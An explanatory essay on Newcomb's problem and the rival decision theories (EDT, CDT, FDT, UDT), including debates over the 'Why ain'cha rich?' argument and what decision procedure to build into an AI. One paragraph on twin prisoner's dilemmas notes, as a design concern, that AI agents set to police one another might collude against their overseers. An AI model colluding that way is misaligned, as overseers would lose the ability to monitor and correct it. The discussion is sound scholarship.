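# Whether success can settle which decision procedure to build into an AI

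## Newcomb's problem and the rival decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and what it values. The main rival theories agree that a rational agent maximises expected value. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total. The theories disagree about which probabilities to use. They usually recommend the same option in everyday decisions, but the disagreement matters when someone has predicted the agent's choice, or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice. AI systems, whose code others can read and copy, may face such situations more often than people do.

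Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, describe a pervasive feeling in their community that one can settle the dispute by simply choosing whichever theory gets the most utility. They think this offers very little guidance. Whether results can settle the dispute depends on what exactly the theories disagree about, which is usually illustrated with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

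### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and it keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a reliable predictor examined the agent, then put the million in the closed box if it expected one-boxing or left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor expected.

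| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) states conditions that most versions of the problem leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, but nothing it thinks or does then can change their contents. The agent cares only about the money and faces the problem once.

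Newcomb's problem also requires that nothing the agent knows about itself changes its confidence that the predictor got it right, whichever choice it makes. This condition is easy to break by accident. In Neal's example, a philosophy student is a contestant on a game show, and the only question in her interview was whether she studies philosophy. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the closed box is empty. The puzzle then disappears, because she may as well take both boxes and get the thousand.

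### Evidence and effects

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule: choose the act that, once learned to be chosen, gives the highest expected value. An act here is the single option taken in one decision. If s ranges over the possible states of the world, the value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that the agent takes a, and U(a, s) is the value of taking a in that state.

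Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule: choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Its formula uses plain probabilities:

C(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), where the act cannot influence any of the states s.

The proviso about the states is necessary. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a student who lists two states, "will pass" and "won't pass", notes that skipping revision is more fun in either, and concludes that she shouldn't study. She wrongly treats whether she passes as settled, even though studying affects it. According to Schwarz, defenders of EDT and CDT accuse each other of versions of this mistake.

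Now let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and count a dollar as one unit of value. Under EDT,

V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy, p, exceeds 0.5005. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing yields an expected $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The threshold is barely above one half because the million is so much larger than the thousand; in general, it is one half plus half the ratio of the small sum to the large one. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal doubts this, and an EDT agent would certainly take only one box.

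Under CDT the states are "full" and "empty". Let q be the agent's probability that the closed box is full. Then

C(one box) = q × 1,000,000

C(both boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

For a CDT agent, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever q is, and p doesn't appear in the comparison. The predictor's accuracy still affects how well the agent expects to do. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent foresees that it will take both boxes, the agent puts the chance of a full box at 1%, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000 and one-boxing worth $10,000. An EDT agent facing the same predictor also values two-boxing at $11,000, but values one-boxing at $990,000. So the two agents disagree only about what one-boxing is worth. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace the disagreement to whether one holds things outside one's control fixed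 when comparing acts.

Schwarz's textbook has a good argument for holding the contents of the boxes fixed. Imagine a friend who helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in the closed one and can secretly signal which choice would pay the agent more. Whatever she has seen, she will signal "take both". An agent that knows what the advice will be doesn't need the signal. However, one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, which is the basis of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT.

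### Choosing what a procedure returns

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a different theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other, because both compute the same sum. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect running the agent's decision procedure. When an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, it imagines the procedure returning "both" in the predictor's model too, which would leave the opaque box empty, so it takes only that box.

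An EDT agent does the same for another reason. It counts any correlation between its act and the outcome, unless its other knowledge accounts for that correlation. An FDT agent ignores a correlation that bypasses its decision procedure, such as one due to a gene that influences both the choice and the outcome. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an FDT agent must reason about what would follow if a mathematical function returned a different output than it does, and that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do this.

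Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older than FDT and closely related to it. An agent using UDT follows the policy that looks best before taking any observations into account, where a policy gives an act, or a probability for each act, in every situation the agent may face. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code and to a string holding all its memories and sensory data. The AI also has a list of programs, each a candidate description of the world, and preferences about how those programs run. For each output it could return on its present input, it works out how the programs would run if its code, and anything logically equivalent to it within the programs, returned that output. It then returns the output with the best expected result, without explicitly revising its probabilities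 in light of what it has seen. The Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions across a probability distribution over histories of the world.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's code, so a UDT agent one-boxes. The table gives the sums for all four theories when the predictor is 99% accurate. The CDT figures are for an agent that foresees its own choice.

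| Theory | What the agent compares | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | The value of each act as news | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |
| CDT | The effects of each act, with the boxes' contents fixed | $10,000 | $11,000 | Both |
| FDT | The possible outputs of its decision procedure | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |
| UDT | Policies, judged before any observation | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |

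EDT recommends a different choice from FDT and UDT when the agent can see into both boxes. In this variant, the predictor supplies the million only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing two full boxes. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, because it already knows what the boxes contain and its choice gives it no further evidence about them. FDT and UDT agents leave the thousand, reasoning that an agent whose policy was to take both boxes would almost always have found the million missing.

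### Standards for acts and procedures for agents

The names of these theories are ambiguous. "CDT" can mean a standard for judging acts, on which an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better expected effects. It can also mean a decision procedure, the process an agent runs to choose its acts. Yudkowsky and Soares read their equation for EDT both ways, as a constraint on how an agent evaluates its options and as an algorithm that a programmer could put into a machine. The algorithm takes beliefs and observations as input, computes the expected value of each act, and carries out the act with the highest value.

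Accepting a standard doesn't commit anyone to running the matching procedure. In chess, a move is good if it leads to a won position against best play, but a player who tried to verify that for every move would lose on time. Newcomb's problem separates the standard from the procedure more sharply. Suppose someone who accepts CDT as the standard for acts is about to build a machine, which the predictor will examine once it is finished. Building the machine is an act, and the prediction is one of its effects. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a machine that one-boxes will collect $990,000 on average and a machine that two-boxes will collect $11,000, so by the CDT standard the builder should build a one-boxer. The builder can consistently add that the machine, once it stands before the boxes, will give up $1,000 for no gain.

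A designer has to choose a decision procedure because the designer won't be there to rule on each act, and the system will meet situations that nobody listed in advance. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) considers the question of which decision rule an engineer should choose to build an agent that scores the most utility over its lifetime. He thinks the question makes sense but denies that the answer tells an agent which act is right once it faces a particular choice.

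### Prediction when the agent is a program

Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's view that Newcomb's problem is science fiction that no real person will ever face. Ahmed is at least close to right about people. Neal argues that a predictor with good statistics on different categories of people could beat the 0.5005 accuracy threshold today, but that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating a person's thoughts, which nobody can do.

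In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network responds. They therefore expect AI systems to face the situations in these thought experiments frequently. A predictor that has the weights and knows the input can run the model and see what it chooses. If the program is deterministic, the prediction is always correct. If the program draws its answers at random, the predictor can learn the probabilities but not the particular draw. If the predictor has to guess the input, its accuracy depends on how good the guess is.

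The same issue arises without a predictor when an agent faces a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its psychological twin, in which each must cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Two CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each, while two EDT agents, or two FDT agents, cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

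A designer shouldn't necessarily want the richer pair. MacDermott and colleagues note that several proposals for keeping AI systems safe have multiple agents police one another, in the hope that mutual defection keeps them honest. Agents that can reason their way to cooperation might collude against their overseers instead.

### What a success criterion has to specify

A success criterion is a rule that ranks acts, policies or decision theories by how well they serve the values of the agents who use them. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. A usable definition must specify what the comparison varies, what it holds fixed, which problems it covers and how it averages the results.

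EDT and CDT agents maximise scores for acts, and Sjölander observes that these scores make no reference to the theories that produce the acts. Comparing theories requires varying the theory, so Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could impose a single decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and who asks which theory would yield the highest average utility.

Which agents finish richer can depend on what the comparison holds fixed. If it fixes the contents of the closed box, two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead every time. If it fixes only the predictor's method and lets the forecasts follow the agents, one-boxers finish $979,000 ahead on average at 99% accuracy. Sjölander's model covers the cases in between. Moving the population from EDT to CDT increases earnings only if it raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than the ratio of the small sum to the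 large one, here one in a thousand. A predictor that goes by age and schooling might not detect the change, whereas one that reads the agents' code would. The comparison also needs to hold the agents' goals fixed. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate in the twin dilemma. A comparison that let goals vary would wrongly attribute their effects to the decision theory.

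No decision theory can win on every problem, since someone could always offer a prize to agents that run a rival theory. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and restrict their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

Which decision theory does better on average depends on which problems and which agents the average includes. Suppose CDT agents lose $979,000 in each Newcomb problem and gain $1,000 in each problem of some more common kind. They come out ahead overall if these other problems occur more than 979 times as often. When the boxes are transparent, FDT agents do far better than CDT agents across everyone who enters the room, but CDT agents do $1,000 better among those who find the million in front of them. Schwarz prefers to compare theories on each problem separately,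 regardless of how the agents came to face it, but admits that he cannot prove this test better than an average over the population.

A criterion begs the question when it includes a specification that only one side's theory would justify. If each act is scored by the average takings of the people who performed it, EDT cannot lose, because the score amounts to EDT's formula with observed frequencies in place of probabilities. CDT likewise cannot lose if each act is scored by what the same agent would have taken from the same boxes, because that amounts to CDT's formula. The two sides can also disagree about which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, but a defender of CDT can answer that the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can no longer affect. Schwarz concludes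 that there is no independent criterion by which FDT always does best on fair problems.

Some specifications have support from outside the dispute. A designer about to write an agent's code has an obvious reason to treat the code as what varies. If predictors will read that code, the designer also has a reason to let their forecasts vary with it. Defenders of EDT and CDT can both accept this, because the code causes the forecasts. They have no such agreement about an agent already standing in front of the filled boxes.

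## The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument and the reply from unequal opportunities

According to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, a decision theory is defective if those who follow it foreseeably end up poorer. The usual target is causal decision theory (CDT), and the usual case is Newcomb's problem, where the test of success is applied to an agent who chooses after the boxes have been filled. Followers of CDT ("causalists") take both boxes and usually leave far poorer than followers of evidential decision theory (EDT), or "evidentialists", who take only the closed one.

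The dispute is about as old as CDT. Allan Gibbard and William Harper circulated an early statement of the theory, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, as a working paper in 1976, and the version they published in 1978 already included a reply to the argument. They thought the only lesson of Newcomb's problem is that a skilled predictor who pays for predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. The argument's name comes from the philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, who reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers sometimes taunted two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart.

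### The premises

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price spelled out the argument in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012). Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, restates it in four steps before attacking it:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

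Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to do what CDT calls irrational, given that everyone knows it will do better on average.

Step 1 assumes that the agent's probabilities match the real chances, though people rarely mention this. Nozick originally specified only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that this confidence doesn't determine the actual payouts, because the agent could be overconfident. Both sides in effect make the assumption, and the average payouts then follow from the predictor's accuracy.

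Step 2 excludes luck from the comparison. A lottery winner ends up richer than people who didn't buy a ticket, but the win doesn't make the purchase wise, because nobody could have foreseen it. The one-boxers' riches are foreseeable. Causalists can therefore accept both starting points and dispute only what evidentialists infer from them.

### One table, two readings

Suppose that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers each face the problem once, and that the predictor is right about 90 people in each group.

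| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 90 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $0 | $900,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 90 people get $1,000 each | $101,000 |

An evidentialist compares the two groups' average winnings, and one-boxers average $799,000 more. A causalist compares people whose boxes have the same contents, and two-boxers get $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. Both comparisons are correct. One-boxers have 80 more full boxes per hundred people, which is worth $800,000 per person, and each gives up $1,000. If the predictor had filled half the boxes in each group, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000.

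Greene explains the two readings by comparing the act to the treatment in a drug trial, where a researcher varies the treatment and controls for everything else. If the researcher controls for whatever the act doesn't cause, the contents of the box stay fixed and two-boxing wins. If the researcher controls only for what the act provides no evidence about, the prediction can vary with the act and one-boxing wins. Greene calls the second experiment nonstandard because it would establish a correlation, not an effect, but doubts that this will trouble evidentialists, who never thought that rational choice depended on effects.

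Ahmed has written that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. The line is quoted in *Newcomb University*, a dialogue that makes fun of the causalist position. In one scene, only experts in avoiding electric shocks stick their fingers into certain outlets and get shocked, while children, animals and freshmen are safe. A causalist would answer that water causes wetness, whereas taking one box doesn't put a million dollars in it. Ahmed's comparison works only if a reliable regularity is a good guide to action even when the act doesn't cause the result.

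### What each agent could have had

Lewis answers the taunt by denying that two-boxers ever had a choice about the million. It was not available when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational", meaning people the predictor expected to take one box. For this reason, 90 of the 100 two-boxers in the table could not have left with more than the $1,000 they took. The 90 successful one-boxers could each have left with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

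James Joyce, another defender of CDT, makes the same reply and illustrates it with a version of the problem. A rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her a thousand dollars. The previous Friday, he paid a million into her account if he expected her to refuse, and nothing if he expected her to accept. If she accepts and has no million, the thousand was the most she could have had, and if she refuses and has the million, she could have had both. Greene quotes the case and likes it because it makes clear that refusing the thousand does not cause her to get the million.

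Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, begins this reply by distinguishing two versions of the evidentialist's argument. In the first, a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return, and one-boxing has an expected return of $900,000, against $101,000 for two-boxing. Wells objects that this version assumes what it is meant to prove, because it calculates expected return with EDT's own formula, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. He thinks evidentialists should instead argue that followers of EDT are richer on average in Newcomb's problem, and that the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't.

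Wells rejects that explanation using a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but yesterday an observer looked at the player and put the million in the closed box if the player seemed to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always makes $1,000. Yet Blue leaves $1,000 behind every month, and Green couldn't have done better. EDT agrees with CDT about this game, because players know their own eye colour and so learn nothing about the closed box from their choice. If someone invented a theory that recommended one-boxing in Bluecomb, and it mostly attracted people with blue eyes, its followers would be rich, but nobody would credit the theory for their wealth.

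Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans people's brains and fills the closed box for those with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On his account, followers of EDT are rich because they tend to have this property, just as Blue is rich because of eye colour.

An evidentialist can accept all of this about Bluecomb and still resist the comparison with Newcomb's problem. Blue knows the relevant fact before choosing, whereas a player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is strong evidence about it. If she did know, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. So Bluecomb shows that being richer isn't always a sign of having chosen well, but Wells needs a further reason to say the same of Newcomb's problem.

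Wells's reason is that success can be a sign of good choices, but only when the players had an equal opportunity to succeed. In a game he calls Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000 on average. Every player has the same chance of finding the cheque, so the difference must come from their choices. In Bluecomb and in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, some players find the million far more often than others, so Wells doesn't trust a comparison of their riches.

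But whether the players in Newcomb's problem had an equal opportunity depends on what counts as part of their circumstances. Wells defines an agent's circumstances by how the things it cares about causally depend on its present acts. By this definition, whether the box is full is part of a player's circumstances, so two-boxers had worse circumstances. An evidentialist could reply that the opportunity was equal, because every player was free to take one box and nine in ten who did so found a million.

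*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* raises a different objection to the reply. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, someone is ready to force an agent to do something but never has to, because the agent does it anyway. Advocates of these cases typically claim that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. According to the paper, anyone who accepts this can't also claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. The objection applies only to causalists who accept the usual description of Frankfurt cases.

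### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Gibbard, Harper and Lewis all describe the one-boxers' million as a reward for predicted irrationality. Lewis prefers the word "pre-rewards", to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the payment. In the online essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an imaginary two-boxer similarly protests that Omega, as the predictor is often called, rewards only people with "irrational dispositions".

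Greene thinks this is a mistake. The predictor fills the closed box when it expects one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is rational. It would even fill the box for a committed causalist whom it expected to take one box by accident. Schwarz, by contrast, imagines rewarding people for their theory in a 2021 blog post also titled *Why ain'cha rich?*. He gives a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread.

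Greene thinks causalists should accept that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem, without softening this by blaming the predictor. They lose little by accepting it, because the reply from unequal opportunities depends only on the fact that most two-boxers faced an empty box. That is true whatever we call the people who faced a full one.

To test the charge, Lewis asked whether evidentialists, too, must admit that a predictor could enrich people for irrationality. He imagined that the predictor instead announces that it will leave the million if and only if it expects the choice that is irrational according to EDT.

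A game in which the predictor leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally is impossible, because every assumption about which choice is irrational leads to a contradiction. If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor leaves the million for expected one-boxers, so one-boxing makes the million nearly certain and is therefore rational. If two-boxing is irrational, the same reasoning makes two-boxing rational. If the options tie, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so the options don't tie.

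In discussion, Lewis faced the objection that an agent could be certain she would choose rationally, infer that the million was not there, and take both boxes. He replied that someone who is already certain what she will do is no longer deliberating.

A causalist can know while choosing that the irrational option will make people rich. An evidentialist can't, because EDT counts an option as rational once she expects it to bring her the million. Lewis had hoped that both sides could accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, but he regretfully concluded that one-boxers may consistently reject it, and he called the result a standoff.

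### When two agents face the same choice

Evidentialists also deny that the richer person always chose better. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, after a game show. Chloe recalls an earlier round with transparent boxes, in which a contestant called Fred saw the million and took only that, leaving the thousand. Erica's left box was empty, so Fred finished richer than her, but she agrees that he chose badly. She says that she and Fred faced different choices, because two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Ahmed holds a similar view.

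It isn't clear that one-boxers and two-boxers pass this test. Weatherson points out that a causalist facing Newcomb's problem thinks the closed box is empty, and an evidentialist thinks it is full, because each foresees her own choice. He is responding to Ahmed, who dismissed a comparison unfavourable to EDT on the ground that the agents had different evidence about what they would do later. Erica could perhaps limit her comparison to people who haven't yet worked out what they will choose, but most of the one-boxers would still have a million dollars in front of them, and most of the two-boxers wouldn't.

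Schwarz thinks this difference is decisive. For him, two people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, so someone choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 doesn't face the same choice as someone choosing between $1,000 and nothing. Ahmed complains that causalists can't justify singling out people with the same box contents without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but says Ahmed can't justify sorting people by their information without begging the question either.

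The philosopher Adam Bales turns this impasse into a general argument. He starts with a principle that both sides could accept: a comparison of earnings reflects the rationality of people's choices only if their circumstances are the same except for the choices themselves and whatever those choices make a difference to. This principle rules out comparing Blue with Green, since nobody's choice makes a difference to their eye colour. In Newcomb's problem, whether it rules out comparing rich one-boxers with poor two-boxers depends on what "make a difference" means. If an act makes a difference only to what it causes, a fair comparison requires the contents of the box to be the same for everyone, so this one is unfair. If an act also makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for, the contents may vary and the comparison is fair.

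Someone who uses the comparison against CDT must therefore reject the causal meaning, and Bales thinks this amounts to rejecting CDT at the outset. He sees the same fault in a simple argument for CDT, which says that rational choice is about making a difference and that making a difference is a matter of causation. An evidentialist would deny the claim about causation. Bales concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument ends in deadlock.

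Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock with a different game. A perfect predictor fills three crates, A, B and C, according to which one it expects the player to take, and the player may take only one. People who take A get $1,000,000, and people who take C get nothing. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware causalist will still take C. She rules out A because B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. Once she is sure that she won't take A, she is also sure that the predictor didn't expect her to take it, and in the remaining cases C never pays less than B and sometimes pays more.

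In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can at least say that they got $1,000 more than they would have by one-boxing. People who take C have no similar defence. When the predictor expects C, all three crates are empty, so every choice would have paid nothing. Hare and Hedden conclude that there is no stalemate here, because C does no better than the other choices even on the causalist's own comparison, which holds the contents fixed.

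Bales replies that the comparison doesn't count against C either. To show that a causalist chose badly, Hare and Hedden need C to be worse than A, and it is worse only if the contents of the crates are allowed to vary with the choice. So they must reject the causal meaning of "make a difference" before their argument starts. Bales seems right that the game doesn't refute CDT, though causalists can't make their usual claim here that their choice earns an extra thousand dollars.

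### Which long run is relevant

Most of Gallow's dialogue is about whether Chloe can find a fair comparison of her own. She wants to keep some connection between choosing well and making money. She and Erica agree to imagine each choice repeated many times, so that luck averages out, and to assume that no choice influences later predictions. Erica compares what each of them would earn in her own long run, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Chloe objects that Erica's long run contains far more money.

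She first proposes comparing both options over the same long run, the one the chooser expects. On this proposal, a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more over that long run. When Chloe takes both boxes, she expects the closed box to be full one time in ten, so two-boxing averages $101,000 and one-boxing would average $100,000.

Erica answers with a game in which a predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it doesn't expect the player to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in those same rounds. The same holds with the colours reversed, so both choices are wrong by Chloe's rule.

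Chloe then suggests opening each door half the time. The money would then also be behind each door half the time, and she reckons she would average $50, as much as any other plan could earn with the money split that way. But the predictor is right about 80% of her individual picks, so she would still average only $20.

While working out where she went wrong, Chloe notices a deeper problem. How often the money is behind the black door depends on how accurate the predictor is and how often the player picks black. If she holds fixed both the accuracy and where the money is, the player must pick black exactly as often as she does. A plan with a different frequency can face the same placement of the money only if the predictor isn't 80% accurate about it. Erica concludes that the attempt to equalise opportunities is confused, because it compares someone predictable with someone who isn't.

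Chloe next tries to make the comparison fair by treating herself as unpredictable too. This goes badly in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Chloe's new rule has her take X seven times in eight, because X would then contain the $100 20% of the time and would seem to be worth $20 on average, the same as Y. Against the actual predictor she averages $11.25. Erica takes Y every time and gets $20, and Chloe admits that she could have done the same.

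Chloe then stops looking for a long run that the choices share. She considers each choice in its own long run and asks how much more the alternative would have earned there. She calls this amount the money that the choice squanders, and says that a choice is irrational if the alternative squanders less. A negative amount means that the choice earned more than the alternative would have.

| Game and choice | Average earnings | What the alternative would have averaged | Money squandered |
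|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes: take one | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Boxes: take both | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Doors: black or white | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelopes: take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelopes: take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

This rule requires two-boxing and allows either door, as Chloe wanted. It also requires her to take envelope X, although people who take X get half as much on average as people who take Y. She accepts this because she sees long-run wealth creation, rather than long-run wealth, as a sign of rationality. Similarly, the size of an heir's fortune doesn't tell us whether he invested it well. She has to give up the idea that rational people end up at least as rich as others who face the same game. Not every causalist needs to follow her, since, as Weatherson stresses, CDT is a family of theories that agree about Newcomb's problem but differ about other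 games.

Erica asks why Chloe doesn't just measure how much a player's fortune grows. Chloe replies that the predictor could pay the contents of the closed box into the player's bank account the day before the choice. A one-boxer's fortune then wouldn't grow when she chose, even though the game was the same in every way that matters. So Chloe compares the player's fortune with what it would have been if the player had chosen differently.

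Erica still thinks she deserves credit for the millions, because leaving the thousand behind is evidence that the millions are there. Chloe says that the predictor could have made all its predictions before the first round, in which case the money was already there. Imagining a long run removes luck from the comparison, but they still disagree about whether evidence is enough to earn credit.

### Where the argument begs the question

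In step 4 of their argument, Ahmed and Price claim that CDT recommends the foreseeably worse option. This is true if it means that people who take both boxes will have less money on average than people who take one. But if it means that two-boxers would have had more by taking one box, a causalist will call it false, since each would have had $1,000 less.

Ahmed and Price's claim about averages is true, but to conclude that two-boxing is irrational, they must also assume that an agent should judge an option by the average earnings of those who choose it in the same evidential situation. This is how EDT scores options, so the assumption begs the question against the causalist. Even evidentialists may not be able to rely on it, because Wells and Weatherson have each described games in which followers of EDT foreseeably end up poorer.

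The reply from unequal opportunities also relies on the disputed premise that an agent deserves no credit for money its choice didn't cause. A causalist can use this premise to defend CDT, because she only needs to show that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument gives her no reason to change her mind. But if she goes further and says that one-boxers are irrational because they squander $1,000, she begs the question against the evidentialist.

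Schwarz thinks everyone agrees about a related choice. If someone can decide, before the predictor makes its forecast, how she will reason about Newcomb's problem, she should decide to reason like a one-boxer. In the same way, a builder who accepts CDT should build a one-boxing machine.

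## What the comparison varies: acts, dispositions or whole decision theories

A causalist can consistently recommend two-boxing to an agent whose boxes are already filled and a one-boxing disposition to an agent the predictor has not yet examined. The first recommendation is based on comparing the acts now open to the agent, and the second on comparing kinds of agent.

### Decision theory as an experiment

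Greene's analogy between choices and drug trials is part of a general method he calls the experimental approach. Many decision theorists start from axioms about rational preference and work out which choices follow. Greene wants them to start from results, and to look for principles only once they know what does well. He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives neither player a reason to prefer one answer, so players who follow it pick at random and match half the time. Real people match much more often, because a large majority say heads. Schelling thought the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever its justification.

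Greene's experiments take place on paper and have three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the decision requires, including its probabilities and its view of what causes what.
2. Imagine a situation in which these beliefs are accurate, so that the real chances match the agent's probabilities. The agent also has unlimited time and computing power.
3. Vary one thing, and work out the average results.

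The second step prevents mistaken beliefs from distorting the comparison. Greene doesn't want to blame a decision theory for the effects of an agent's false beliefs, just as nobody would blame a flu treatment for failing to cure a patient who only thinks he has flu.

The method doesn't specify what to vary in the third step, and Greene thinks this is what the dispute over Newcomb's problem is really about. If we vary the act while holding the prediction fixed, the comparison favours two-boxing whether the boxes are closed or transparent, which agrees with CDT. If we vary the act without holding the prediction fixed, it favours one-boxing when the boxes are closed and two-boxing when they are transparent, which agrees with EDT.

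The third experiment varies the whole decision theory. Some agents get a theory that recommends one-boxing and others get a theory that recommends two-boxing, and the predictor then examines them all. The one-boxers now do better in both versions. This experiment is as causal as the first, since it controls for everything that an agent's decision theory doesn't affect. It doesn't control for the prediction, because the agent's theory affects it. Greene therefore thinks that someone can favour one-boxing and still hold that rational choice is about effects. From this point of view, he says, treating the dispute as one about formulas for expected utility is "a needless distraction".

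A test of acts begins when the agent can act, and a test of theories begins when the agent can adopt a theory. So if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the agent's choice of theory can't affect the forecast. An experimenter could still vary whatever produced the agent, but Greene says this tests an "agent generator" and does not measure how rationally the agent decides. An engineer deciding which rule to build into a machine is comparing the outputs of an agent generator. This is sensible, but on Greene's view it is a different study from one of the agent's rationality.

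### The smoking lesion

Greene's second test case is the smoking lesion, a standard problem for EDT. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes it is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a certain condition tends to cause both. Among people who have the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people who don't have it. Most people think Susan should smoke, but EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't, because her smoking would be evidence that she has the condition.

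Suppose 20 people in every 100 have the lesion, all of them get cancer, and nobody else does. If most of the 20 smoke and most of the other 80 don't, a survey will find far more cancer among smokers. But the same 20 get cancer whether everyone adopts a theory that tells them to smoke or everyone adopts one that tells them to refrain. The only difference is that everyone has the pleasure of smoking in the first case and nobody does in the second. Greene concludes that refraining is irrational because it prevents only the pleasure, and he thinks this explains the irrationality better than an appeal to intuition does.

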